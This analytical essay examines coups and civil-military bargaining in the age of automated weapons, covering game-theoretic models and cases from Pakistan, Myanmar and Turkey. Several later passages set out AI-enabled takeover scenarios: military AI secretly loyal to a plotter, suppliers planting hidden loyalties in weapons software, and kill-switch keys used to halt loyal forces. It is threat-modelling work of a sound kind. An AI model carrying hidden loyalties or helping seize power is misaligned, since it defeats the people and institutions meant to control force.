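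At the other extreme, the threat from the population is so great that the ruler has to grant whatever the army wants. This is tutelage, and Svolik's example is Cuba in 1936. Between the two extremes, rulers and officers bargain. Officers hint at intervention to win concessions, and rulers test whether they mean it.

*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) models this with game theory and concludes that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is intermediate. The army has little bargaining power when the threat is small, and it gets its way without intervening when the threat is very large. A long period without coups is therefore weak evidence of civilian control, since officers could equally be getting their way without one.

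### Why the bargaining can still end in a coup

A coup hurts both sides, so in principle they should always prefer a deal. They can fail to reach one because neither knows how far the other will go. Suppose a general demands control over promotions. The president values that control at 30 points and would lose 100 points in a coup, so refusing makes sense only if the chance of a coup is below 30 percent. If the president puts the chance at 10 percent but the general is determined, the president refuses and a coup follows, even though both would have preferred a deal.

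The general can also misjudge the president. After one success, the general might demand something worth 60 points, which the president would now refuse even at a 50 percent risk of a coup. The general must then either carry out the threat or lose much of the influence that the threat has brought so far. The president can't tell from talking to the general whether the threat is real, because a general who is bluffing also has reason to sound determined.

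In Svolik's account, Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif took this gamble twice. In 1998 the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, proposed a National Security Council that would give the army a permanent role in security affairs, which in Karamat's view included the economy. Sharif, who had won a landslide the year before, forced him to resign. In 1999, when Sharif had less public support to protect him and the army was resentful after its defeat in the Kargil War against India, he tried to dismiss Karamat's successor, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed him. His success against Karamat may have misled him about his chances against Musharraf.

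Officers who hold keys can threaten to let a permission lapse, which is a milder threat than a coup. It is also easier to believe, because they have less to lose by carrying it out, and it may settle many disputes early. But keys also create a new risk of misjudgment. A president may suspect that a technician could bypass the general, and the surest way to find out is to try. The general could see the attempt as the first step towards an arrest.

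### Whether automation moves the soldiers' influence or abolishes it

Svolik lists the army's size, its labour-intensive nature and its skill in large-scale violence among the sources of its importance. Automation could remove most of the labour without reducing the army's capacity for violence. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a despot might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion", which a ruler would not have to do with drones.

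If a ruler personally controlled such a force, as in the Forethought scenario of AI loyal to one leader, Svolik's dilemma would disappear, because the ruler could stop an uprising of any size and would owe the army nothing. If generals controlled access to the force instead, they would have the influence the whole army used to have, and they would no longer need to share the gains with the colonels and sergeants below them.

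A ruler who tries to avoid depending on the generals may also come to depend on someone else. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski model rulers who rely on specialised security agencies to stop opponents from organising. These agencies, too, can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. An intelligence service that ran the drones' credentials, or the engineers who updated them, would be well placed to do the same.

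To eliminate this influence, a ruler would have to control the orders, credentials, updates and repairs without relying on anyone. No ruler could do all that work alone, so it would require AI capable of running the whole system. Without such AI, the influence would probably shift to whoever did the work. Officers have a further advantage during the transition, because a ruler who still depends on a human army needs its cooperation to replace it. Senior officers could demand control over access to the new machines in return.

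### Turkey: memoranda backed by earlier coups

Turkey's generals intervened three times by issuing demands instead of seizing the government. On 12 March 1971 the four top commanders demanded a strong government that would end political violence, and warned that the army would otherwise take power. Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned the same day. In February 1997 tanks drove through Sincan, near Ankara, and later that month the generals pressed Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan to accept a list of measures against political Islam. He signed it and resigned in June.

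On 27 April 2007 the general staff warned on its website that it would defend secularism in the dispute over who should become president. This time the government rebuked the generals and called an early election. It won with about 47 percent of the vote, and its candidate, Abdullah Gül, became president.

The commanders controlled the tanks on all three occasions, so control over weapons alone cannot explain why the third attempt failed. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* emphasises both the officers' view of themselves as guardians of a secular state and the 1982 constitution, which they had introduced under military rule. That constitution made the National Security Council, where commanders sat with ministers, a second centre of power beside the elected government. In 1997 the generals made their demands through the council. By 2007 reforms had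 reduced it to an advisory body, and the government had a large parliamentary majority.

The threat of force still mattered, because the army had carried out full coups in 1960 and 1980, and a memorandum from an army that had never staged one would have been less frightening. The three cases also differ in other ways, and the commanders of 2007 may never have intended to act. Even so, the comparison supports Svolik's view that elected governments can use their popularity to deter officers. Part of that deterrence presumably comes from conscripts who voted for the government, and replacing them with drones would remove that part.

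Turkey's government later took much stronger measures to control its army.

### Myanmar: a veto written into the constitution

Myanmar's generals wrote their veto into the constitution before they let civilians govern. The 2008 constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers whom the commander-in-chief selects, and changing its main provisions takes the votes of more than three quarters of all members. A full parliament has 166 officers and 498 elected members, for a total of 664. The elected members make up exactly three quarters, so an amendment they all supported would still be one vote short if no officer voted for it.

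The commander-in-chief also chooses the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, which gives the army control of the police. The army runs its own affairs without civilian supervision.

Myanmar's generals were able to write the constitution because they had ruled by force for decades, but the constitution then gave them a veto they could use without threatening anybody. Officers in parliament could use it by voting, which takes no weapon or authorization key. In March 2020 they blocked an attempt by the governing party, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy, to reduce their share of seats.

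The veto did not cover ordinary laws, however. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons were foreign citizens. In 2016 her party used its ordinary majority to create a new post for her, state counsellor, from which she led the government. The officers objected but lacked the votes to stop it.

In November 2020 the party won another landslide. The army alleged fraud, and the civilian authorities rejected its complaints. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and the president, and the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, took power. The army's secure legal veto had not made it safe for civilians to defy it. The civilians may have thought the army would not risk its many privileges, and the generals apparently did not expect the resistance that grew into a nationwide civil war.

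### Pakistan: one officer above the army and the strategic forces

Pakistan comes closest to having a senior officer who controls both the army and the people who manage the country's most powerful weapons. Its constitutional amendment of 13 November 2025 made the army chief also the Chief of Defence Forces. The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, in The Gazette of Pakistan, replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The chairman was a separate four-star officer who had overseen the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints the new commander, but only from the army and on the army chief's recommendation.

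The amendment also protects the army chief, Asim Munir, personally, because he holds the five-star rank of field marshal. He is the only five-star officer, according to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. A field marshal keeps the rank for life and has lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution. Parliament can remove a field marshal only through the procedure for impeaching a president, which takes a two-thirds majority, whereas the National Assembly can remove the prime minister by a simple majority.

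The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* gives the strategic commander a three-year term, requires the army chief's recommendation for another, and exempts the commander from the usual rules on a general's retirement and removal. No court may review the appointment. The first commander is General Aamer Raza, previously chief of the general staff at army headquarters (The Express Tribune, *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC*, July 2026).

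On 20 August 2026 both houses of parliament passed two further laws. The *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (Gazette of Pakistan) gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all the services and the power to retire or discharge personnel, except those in certain constitutional posts. According to Abbasi's *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure*, he answers to the federal government and needs the prime minister's approval for some personnel decisions. The *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (National Assembly of Pakistan) changes the membership of the body of ministers and commanders that decides on nuclear use. It gives the army chief the seat formerly held by the joint chairman and adds the strategic commander as a member.

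The prime minister still chairs the authority, but retired Indian generals writing in The Quint (2026) expect civilian oversight to become merely informational. They are hardly neutral about Pakistan, but the earlier history of its nuclear command gives a better reason to doubt civilian control. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier, describes how President Ghulam Ishaq Khan handed all nuclear matters to the army chief before leaving office in July 1993. A new prime minister and president took office after an election that autumn, but the army kept control of nuclear policy. The brigadier judges that the military had been in effective control since 1977, regardless of who was formally in charge.

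The same history suggests that custody of nuclear weapons is more a result of the army's political power than a cause of it. Generals ruled Pakistan for years before it had a bomb, and the soldiers who deposed Sharif in 1999 did not need one to do so. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) likewise argues that the amendment formalises a dominance the military already had in practice.

The army also has influence that doesn't depend on missiles or tanks. Dawn's *Pildat report finds democratic institutions intact in form but constrained in practice* describes an investment council, the SIFC, that operates outside normal ministerial and parliamentary oversight. Pildat, a Pakistani research group, adds that the civilian government fully endorses the arrangement and that the brief war with India in May 2025 strengthened it. So a government may accept an army's veto willingly, and not only under pressure,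 because the army also protects it from its rivals.

The new laws can still matter because they make the army's position harder to reverse. *Pakistan's New Military Tutelage* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, distinguishes contingent tutelage from tutelage that has become part of a country's institutions. In 1998 a popular prime minister could push out an army chief who asked for too much, but a later prime minister who wanted to remove Munir would need the votes of two thirds of parliament.

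For an automated army, the rule on appointments is probably the most important part of Pakistan's system. Suppose using the drones requires approval from the president and any two of three generals, which gives the president an index of 1/2 and each general 1/6. Now suppose one general picks another, who always signs when told to. The president and the first general can then authorize anything together, and each has an index of 1/2. The third general's index falls to zero, although the software still lists three key-holders.

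Real appointees are less predictable than that. Pakistan's strategic commander may become more independent once in office, since the usual rules for removing a general do not apply to him. But he needs the army chief's support for a second term, and a prime minister who distrusts him can only replace him with someone the army chief has recommended.

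## Whether key-holding officers are likelier to seize power

Pervez Musharraf and Min Aung Hlaing took over their governments even though they already had a veto over policy, though such a veto may give other generals little reason to do the same. Whether authorization keys would make such takeovers more common depends on how coups succeed. Research on past coups suggests that plotters win less by fighting than by convincing other soldiers that they have already won.

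### Why officers join coups they dislike

Coups are rarely bloody, even though both sides usually have tanks. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, tries to explain this by treating coups as coordination games, which Singh defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by the political science site Good Authority). He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or an election among officers, won by the more popular side. He draws on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana.

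Suppose two colonels command the only regiments near the capital. One likes the government and the other likes the plotters, but neither wants to fight the other. Each colonel scores 2 if both regiments end up on the side that colonel prefers, 1 if both end up on the other side, and 0 if they split. If the loyal colonel thinks the other regiment will join the coup with probability q, joining scores q on average and staying loyal scores 2(1 − q). Joining is better once q is above two thirds, so a loyal colonel who is 70 percent sure that the other will join should join too, despite disliking the coup. Likewise, the colonel who likes the plotters should stick with the government if the chance of the loyal colonel joining is below one third.

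The game has two stable outcomes. Either both colonels obey the government or both obey the plotters. Which one occurs depends on what each colonel expects the other to do. This is why plotters rush to seize radio and television stations. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains Singh's view that an effective broadcast announces that the coup has already won and does not waste time on the plotters' grievances. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

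Tom Davidson, lead author of the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, describes another tactic from Singh's book in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plot's leader gathers the top commanders and announces that all of them have agreed to a coup. Each suspects that the others really have, so nobody objects and they all go along with it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way against a majority that opposed it, as long as its members did not know how many others agreed with them.

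The Soviet coup of 1991 is a hard test for Singh's theory, because the plotters held the top posts and lost. Singh argues they lost because Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded soldiers and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters then called off the attack on parliament because they no longer expected anyone to carry it out.

Other cases fit Singh's theory less well. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points to a failed Ghanaian coup in 1967 that Singh counts as support. The plotters controlled the message, but loyal mid-level officers still arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered them over a mobile phone while crowds surrounded their tanks.

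The historian Orbach adds two cases that predate Singh's sample. In Germany in July 1944, officers who had gone along with the plot against Hitler began to desert it once the radio announced that he was alive. Both sides had assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. These cases arguably refine Singh's theory more than they refute it, since the emperor's order changed what every officer expected the others to do. But they suggest that loyalty can determine what officers expect of each other before the plotters can make a broadcast.

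The theory also lacks a direct statistical test. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) notes that the theorists who model coordination and the researchers who collect data on coups have worked largely separately. Few researchers have estimated a coordination model from real cases.

### Why senior officers succeed more often

Singh finds that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank, because generals can use their connections and authority to make the outcome look settled. He divides plotters into the top, usually generals; the middle, from majors to colonels, who command the fighting units; and the bottom, from captains down to enlisted soldiers.

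*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) divides coup plotters into two groups and covers a longer period, 1950 to 2017. Its "elite officers" are much like the top officers in Koehler and Albrecht's count and include members of ruling juntas. All other plotters are "combat officers".

| Plotters | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
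| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The two groups differ in political position rather than rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser counts as a combat officer in the 1952 coup against Egypt's king, although a general took part. He counts as an elite officer in 1954, when he sat on the junta but was still a colonel. At least 49 of the combat officers' coups included a general. In 2018, Albrecht and Ferdinand Eibl had already argued, based on coups in the Middle East and North Africa, that elite officers are better at coordinating a plot.

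The colonels directly command most of the soldiers, so top officers' high success rate probably comes more from authority and information than from firepower. Keys to an automated force would give top officers firepower as well. They could also give it to someone without that authority and information, such as a technical officer who issues credentials but whom no other commander would follow.

Replacing colonels and captains with machines would remove the ranks that have made most coup attempts. Elite officers made 191 of the 477 attempts and 146 of the 229 successful ones. If theirs had been the only attempts, the success rate would have been 76 percent instead of 48, but more than a third fewer governments would have been overthrown. To overthrow as many governments at that 76 percent rate, elite officers would have had to attempt about 300 coups, 57 percent more than they did. So a higher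 chance of success per attempt does not by itself mean more successful coups.

The coups that remained might do more lasting damage. Albrecht and colleagues found that a coup by combat officers roughly doubled the chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy within about two years, while a coup by elite officers had no clear effect. They reason that combat officers, as outsiders, break up the ruling group, while elite officers mostly rearrange it. The evidence for this contrast is thin because the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

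### Why success rates are a poor measure of danger

These rates cover only attempted coups. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until their chance of success justifies the risk of execution. If so, the success rate measures how much risk plotters will accept and reveals little about how vulnerable the government was. Capozza uses this to explain why the rate has stayed near one half even as coup attempts have become much rarer.

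In a simple model that weighs only what a plotter could gain or lose, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above loss ÷ (gain + loss). For a plotter with as much to lose as to gain, that threshold is 50 percent. If everyone moved exactly at the break-even point, the 76 percent success rate of elite officers would mean that they had about 3.2 times as much to lose as to gain, and the 29 percent rate of combat officers would mean that they had only 0.4 times as much. That is plausible, since a chief of staff already has power and a comfortable life, while a captain has much less to give up. The gap in success rates could therefore reflect caution as well as skill. Real plotters misjudge their chances, though, and some have to move early because they are about to be arrested.

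If holding keys improved a general's chances of a successful coup, the general might act sooner. A general who would have waited ten years for a 50 percent chance might have it in three. Coup attempts would become more frequent while their success rate stayed the same, so a steady success rate would not show that keys were harmless.

Capozza also models a participant's weight in a coup as depending on arms, command and proximity. Extra people add nothing unless they bring one of these, so in Capozza's words "a mass mob is not a small coup". The crowds in Moscow and Istanbul fit this claim poorly, because they made soldiers hesitate. The claim would fit an automated army better, because a crowd cannot make drones hesitate. In such an army, a general's key would bring both arms and command, and the general's own distance from the capital might matter less as long as the drones were close to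 it.

### How keys would change each stage of a coup

Recruitment is easier when a plot needs fewer people. In a human army, a general has to sound out the commanders of several units, and any of them could report the plot. If each recruit has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, a plot with 20 recruits stays secret 36 percent of the time (0.95^20), compared with 86 percent for a plot with three. But keys also make particular recruits harder to replace. A general who fails to win over one colonel can try another, but has no alternative to the air force commander if that commander's signature is required. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining keys.

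Plotters may also need to know whether the AI systems would cooperate. Forethought's paper suggests that armies are unlikely to deploy systems trained to take part in coups, and more likely to deploy systems whose training never covered the subject. Those systems might obey orders to take part in a coup, but nobody could be sure beforehand. A general could test a copy of the software in a simulated coup, which is not possible with a human officer, but anyone who noticed the test would have good reason to question its purpose.

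Preparations would also be easier to hide among routine drone flights than in a battalion, which draws ammunition and fuel and whose soldiers talk to their families. But every signed order and new certificate may leave an entry in a log. A log can stop a coup only if somebody outside the plot reads it in time and can act on it. If the general's own staff keep the log, or if an alert reaches the defence ministry only after the drones have arrived, the log will mainly be useful as evidence at a trial. The prospect of such evidence may still deter some plotters, because it makes failure more dangerous for them.

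Once an officer signs an order to drones, no soldier has to consent to it. Commanders of human units have often hidden the purpose of a coup from their troops by calling it an exercise, and the plan can fail if the troops realise what they are doing. Plotters using drones wouldn't need a cover story. Drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour would reach a capital 30 kilometres from their base in 18 minutes, before most ministers had heard about the coup. However, today's drones can't arrest a cabinet or run a ministry, so the plotters would still need some people to do that.

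Keys would probably make the biggest difference to how plotters deal with fence-sitters. Singh's theory is about officers who watch one another, but a drone's software checks a signature regardless of who is winning, so a television broadcast would not affect it. The plotters would have to persuade only the people who still matter, such as other key-holders, the administrators who issue credentials and the commanders of any human units. With fewer people to watch, each could also find out more easily what the others intend, so it would be harder for a small minority to pass itself off as the whole army.

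The few officers who hold keys may be unable to wait to see who wins. Capozza argues that the winners of a coup purge those who backed the losers, which leads undecided officers to act early instead of letting others take the risks. A log of signatures would make it even harder to stay neutral, because the winner could check who had signed what, and when. That pressure could help either side, because a key-holder who expected the government to survive would have the same reason to declare for it quickly.

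Automation could also make a contested coup more violent. According to The Strategy Bridge, the officers Singh interviewed were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or to fire on others from their own army. A general who risks only drones has less reason to give in. Singh says coups are not usually battles, but one could become a battle if two generals each controlled part of the force and neither backed down, and that would endanger the capital's residents.

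After a coup, the new rulers need the country to function. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back to civilians because of widespread discontent. Strikes could still have this effect on generals who had only armed drones, which cannot collect taxes or keep hospitals open. Forethought expects strikes to lose much of their force only if AI can also replace the strikers, and that would take much more than an automated army.

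The plotters would also have to share power among themselves. If three generals combined their keys to seize the government, each might be able to block the new ruler's orders the next day. The new ruler would therefore want to reissue the credentials and exclude the other two. Generals who saw this coming would be reluctant to join. Capozza similarly argues, in relation to purges, that fear of the plotters wins them support only up to a point, because a junta that officers fear too much is not worth joining. In a human army, a new ruler who discards an ally risks angering the ally's troops. A promise to share power is harder to believe when the ruler can remove an ally just by revoking a certificate.

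### Why the power to block is not enough

This assumes that the plotters can send the force into action, which many key-holders could not do. If drones move only when both the president and a general have signed the order, the general can block them but cannot send them to surround the palace without the president. To seize power, the general would have to steal or coerce the president's signature, persuade an administrator to change the rules, or find other troops.

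Officers who can block orders can still bring down a government that someone else is attacking. If an uprising or a mutinous regiment threatens the president, a general can refuse to sign the order to defend the palace and bargain with whichever side is winning. The general then helps decide whether the president falls, as in Tunisia in 2011, but may not get to choose the successor.

### How plotters could win by halting loyal forces

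If the general's key can also halt units that are already active, plotters with a small force of their own would only need to keep the army from intervening for a few hours, rather than control it.

Suppose 5,000 soldiers and armed machines defend a capital, and each machine is as effective as one soldier. Coup plotters have 600 loyal troops, and one plotter holds a key that halts every machine in the city.

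| Share of defenders that are machines | Defenders left after the halt | Defenders per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4,000 | 6.7 |
| 80 percent | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 98 percent | 100 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the halt barely helps the plotters. In the last, 600 soldiers become by far the largest active force in the capital, although they are outnumbered eight to one on paper. A halt therefore becomes more dangerous as more of the army is automated. It also removes much of the uncertainty in Singh's game, because plotters can be sure that halted machines will not intervene, whereas they would have to convince loyal human battalions to stay in their barracks.

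Davidson describes a version that needs no halt signal. If 10 percent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough. Having most of the army stand aside leaves the outcome to whoever still acts, even though inaction looks like the cautious choice for a machine that cannot tell which of two rival governments is lawful.

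Two safeguards in Forethought's paper could also help coup plotters who command human troops. The paper recommends a hard-coded switch that lets people shut down autonomous weapons remotely. This would help if the weapons were being used in a coup, but plotters with human troops could use the same switch against a loyal force. The paper also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army solely responsible for dealing with an insurrection. The ban would prevent a rebellious general from using drones, but it would also prevent the government from using them against the general's soldiers, so a small human army might decide the outcome.

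Halting a force has drawbacks for plotters too. If they need drones themselves, they have to halt only those loyal to the government, which takes a more selective key. A sudden shutdown could also prompt the police and human units to mobilise, and it could leave the country open to a foreign attack. Loyal technicians might restart some of the machines by hand. A halt could be decisive if it lasts until the plotters hold the palace, the control room and the president, but a ten-minute halt may achieve nothing.

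### Who else could seize an automated force

Political leaders, as well as generals, could seize power. Davidson thinks established democracies resist military coups well but have looked less robust against leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, and cites Hungary and Venezuela. AI could strengthen such leaders in particular, because a president can argue openly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, just as earlier weapons did what their operators wanted whether or not it was legal. A general could not openly ask for robots that obeyed the general over the president without revealing a plan to seize power.

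American law may not settle the matter. Davidson believes that a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but is not confident that the wording forbids one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that President Trump wants the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons to make military AI respect the chain of command, which the president heads. If engineers took that instruction literally, the machines would obey the president over a rebellious general. This would protect against a military coup but not against one led by the president.

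A general's best opportunity to seize power is likely to come from everyday operations. Using drones daily requires standing permissions, which could let generals commit drones for ordinary military reasons even though no one had decided to trust those generals with the government's survival.

Suppliers could also seize power. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over its government, and gives two reasons. The weapons needed soldiers, who were trained by the army and committed to the law, and several rival manufacturers would have had to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one or two AI companies pulled far ahead and designed most of the army's systems, a takeover would need little or no collusion. Companies have helped overthrow governments before, as when an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer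 country, but they relied on other people's soldiers.

A supplier would still face a harder technical task than a general. An automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and the supplier would have to build a hidden loyalty into enough of them to win. Military reviewers would be looking for such tampering, if only because they worry about foreign spies. A general with a valid credential doesn't have to hide anything in the software. But the supplier's tampering could stay hidden for years, whereas the government knows who its generals are and can watch them.

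Hackers could try to seize power without military rank or a contract. In the hacking route that Forethought's paper describes, an attacker disables some military systems and takes control of others to use as a small force, much as a general might. But governments are already used to defending their networks against outsiders, and those defences may do little against an officer who has authorised access.

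Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he calls "very made up", because a coup would require a couple of steps that are each less likely than not. Davidson tries 40 percent for each of two steps, which gives 16 percent, then wonders whether the total should be higher, since either a company or the head of state could take those steps. This reasoning does not produce a separate estimate for generals. In an established democracy, it seems reasonable to worry more about the head of state than about the generals, because the head of state can more easily justify demanding the machines' loyalty. The generals may be in the stronger position in a country where the army already chooses its own commanders and limits what civilians can do.

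### Whether generals would try more often

Most generals who could attempt a coup never do. In established democracies, attempts are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and, as Forethought points out, expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Generals do not seriously consider ordering an attack on parliament because they expect their colonels to refuse.

It is uncertain how much of this protection would survive automation. The generals' own loyalty might, since it comes from decades of training and a career among people who would despise a coup. But if machines replaced their subordinates, generals would no longer expect a refusal from below, unless engineers built a similar refusal into the machines. The long record of obedience in these countries comes from armies that had both protections, so it is not evidence of how well either would work alone.

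Holding a key could also change what a general stands to gain from a coup. Consider a general who values ruling the country at 100, an ordinary retirement at 0 and a failed coup at −100. If the general expects an ordinary retirement, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the key already gives the general a secure veto over policy, worth 60, the chance would have to be above 80 percent, because the general would gain less by succeeding and lose more by failing.

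If holding a key raised a general's chance of a successful coup from 30 to 70 percent, the general with ordinary prospects might be tempted to try, but the one with a secure veto would not. This is somewhat reassuring, though the country avoids a coup by letting the general keep the veto. The calculation also omits conscience and ambition. Many officers never weigh a coup at all because they think it would be wrong, and some may be ambitious enough to attempt one even when the calculation is against it.

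The danger is greatest when a general expects to lose the key. If the alternative to a coup is dismissal and a trial, which the general values at −50, any chance of success above 25 percent makes a coup the better option, so this general would have acted even at 30 percent. A ruler who fears a key-holding general has good reason to take the key away, but trying to do so may provoke the coup the ruler fears, as Nawaz Sharif's attempt to dismiss Musharraf did.

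## How rulers try to take the leverage back

Other rulers have kept trying to weaken their generals despite Sharif's failure, because leaving the generals alone is also dangerous. An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) reports that coups accounted for more than two thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

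A few countries, such as Costa Rica, avoid the dilemma by having no army. Most rulers who worry about it turn to coup-proofing, which makes a coup harder through measures such as purges, loyal appointments and rival forces. How well these measures would work against a general with a key depends partly on why armies turn on rulers.

### Two models of the dilemma

McMahon and Slantchev think a serious foreign threat gives officers a reason not to stage a coup, because a general who seizes power in wartime also takes over the war and has to defeat both the ruler and the enemy to benefit. The usual view, which they think overlooks this, is that such a threat makes coups more likely because the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet it.

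In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources the army gets. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever ends up in charge faces the threat. Each side's chance of winning either fight is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. For the general, ruling the country is worth 1, losing either fight is worth 0, and serving the current ruler is worth something in between.

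Suppose the general's army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup would succeed 80 percent of the time. Serving the ruler is worth 0.6 to the general, and attempting a coup subtracts 0.1 from whatever the general gets, whether or not it works.

| Strength of the threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
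| 4 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The general prefers a coup when the threat is weak, but stays loyal if the threat is at least (s/c) × [s/(s+1) − (b+c)], where s is the army's strength, b is the value of serving the ruler and c is the cost of a coup. With the numbers above, that threshold is 4.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, if the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is, the ruler can always prevent a coup, though sometimes only by giving the army less than it needs to fight the enemy. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a large threat builds a strong army, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general uses that army against the government. In a correction to their article, McMahon and Slantchev cite one study that found coups less likely during wars and another that found them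 less likely even during crises.

In Paine's (2022) *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, officers can also decline to save the ruler from an uprising and let somebody else take over, as Tunisia's army did in 2011. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so its officers have little reason to risk much for the current ruler.

For example, suppose a general's post is worth 100, and a general who fights an uprising has a 50% chance of keeping it and otherwise loses everything. Fighting is then worth 50 on average. The general does better by standing aside if the opposition is moderate and would let the general stay on in a post worth 80, but will fight revolutionaries who would shoot the whole officer corps.

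| | McMahon and Slantchev | Paine |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A ruler and a general | A dictator and the military, with a threat from a popular uprising or rebellion |
| Ruler's choices | The general's ability and social group, and the army's resources | Whether to favour a competent army or coup-proofing |
| Officers' choices | Stay loyal or attempt a coup | Stay loyal, attempt a coup or decline to save the ruler |
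| What keeps a strong army loyal | A threat so large that power is not worth seizing | An opposition so radical that it endangers everyone in the regime |
| Result | The ruler hires the ablest general; coups come from uncertainty about the threat | Rulers favour competence only in narrow circumstances |

The models differ on whether an outside threat makes it safe for a ruler to strengthen the army. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, that depends on the size of the threat. In Paine's, a large but moderate protest movement can be the worst case for a ruler, because the officers could accept its victory.

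### Which assumptions fail with machines

McMahon and Slantchev assume that whatever strengthens the army against an enemy also strengthens it against the ruler, though they accept that some weapons, such as submarines, may be of little use in a coup. Software could let the army use a weapon against an enemy but not against the ruler. A general might be allowed to use 5,000 drones at the border and none within 200 kilometres of the capital. The ruler could then strengthen the army without strengthening a future plotter, as long as the general cannot change the permissions.

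The ruler in their model also needs a general, but only one more competent than the ruler. The model implies that if AI let the ruler direct the force better than any general could, the ruler would not hire one.

They also consider whether an army could become too large and complex for anyone to organise a coup, which might help explain why the Soviet, North Korean and Chinese armies have been politically quiet. They set the idea aside mainly because most countries do not have enough people for such an army. Machines would remove that limit, but size would no longer protect against a coup, since 50,000 drones controlled by one key are no harder to bring into a coup than 50.

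Paine's argument depends on the next government wanting to keep the army, and in a human army that means keeping many of its officers. But a new government could keep an automated army and replace the general. If it can easily issue a new credential, the general has a good reason to fight for the current ruler. A general who controls the credentials, however, can offer the opposition a working army in exchange for a job.

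Automation could narrow or widen the gap in knowledge that causes coups in the 2015 model. Drones could send pictures of the enemy straight to the ruler's office, so that the general no longer knows more about the threat than the ruler does. But if the general's staff run the software that interprets millions of images, the ruler may depend on them more than before.

### Why a dismissal can provoke a coup

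The simplest way to deal with a powerful general is dismissal. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who still had the support of most of the army and overthrew Obote in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, the dismissal of the chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, set off a rebellion in 1998. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses these cases to question the common view that rulers purge their officers when they most fear a coup, since that is also when the officers are best able to respond.

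In Sudduth's two-period model, the ruler decides how far to weaken the officers through a purge. The officers see this and can attempt a coup immediately or wait. The purge reduces a coup's chance of success only in the second period, because dismissed officers keep some influence over their supporters for a while. The officers therefore compare their chance of success now with their chance later.

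Suppose officers would have a 20 percent chance of success if they moved against the ruler this year and, without a purge, a 50 percent chance next year. The ruler can safely weaken them until next year's chance is also 20 percent. If the ruler weakens them further, the officers do better to strike at once. If their chance is already 50 percent and would otherwise stay there, any purge gives them a reason to act now. Rulers should therefore purge officers when they are temporarily weak, to keep them from recovering.

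To test this, Sudduth collected news reports on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders purged officers or security chiefs in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Sudduth expected rulers who had come to power in a coup to purge more than others, especially early on, because the coup's success had just shown potential rivals how much support the new ruler had. The data supported this.

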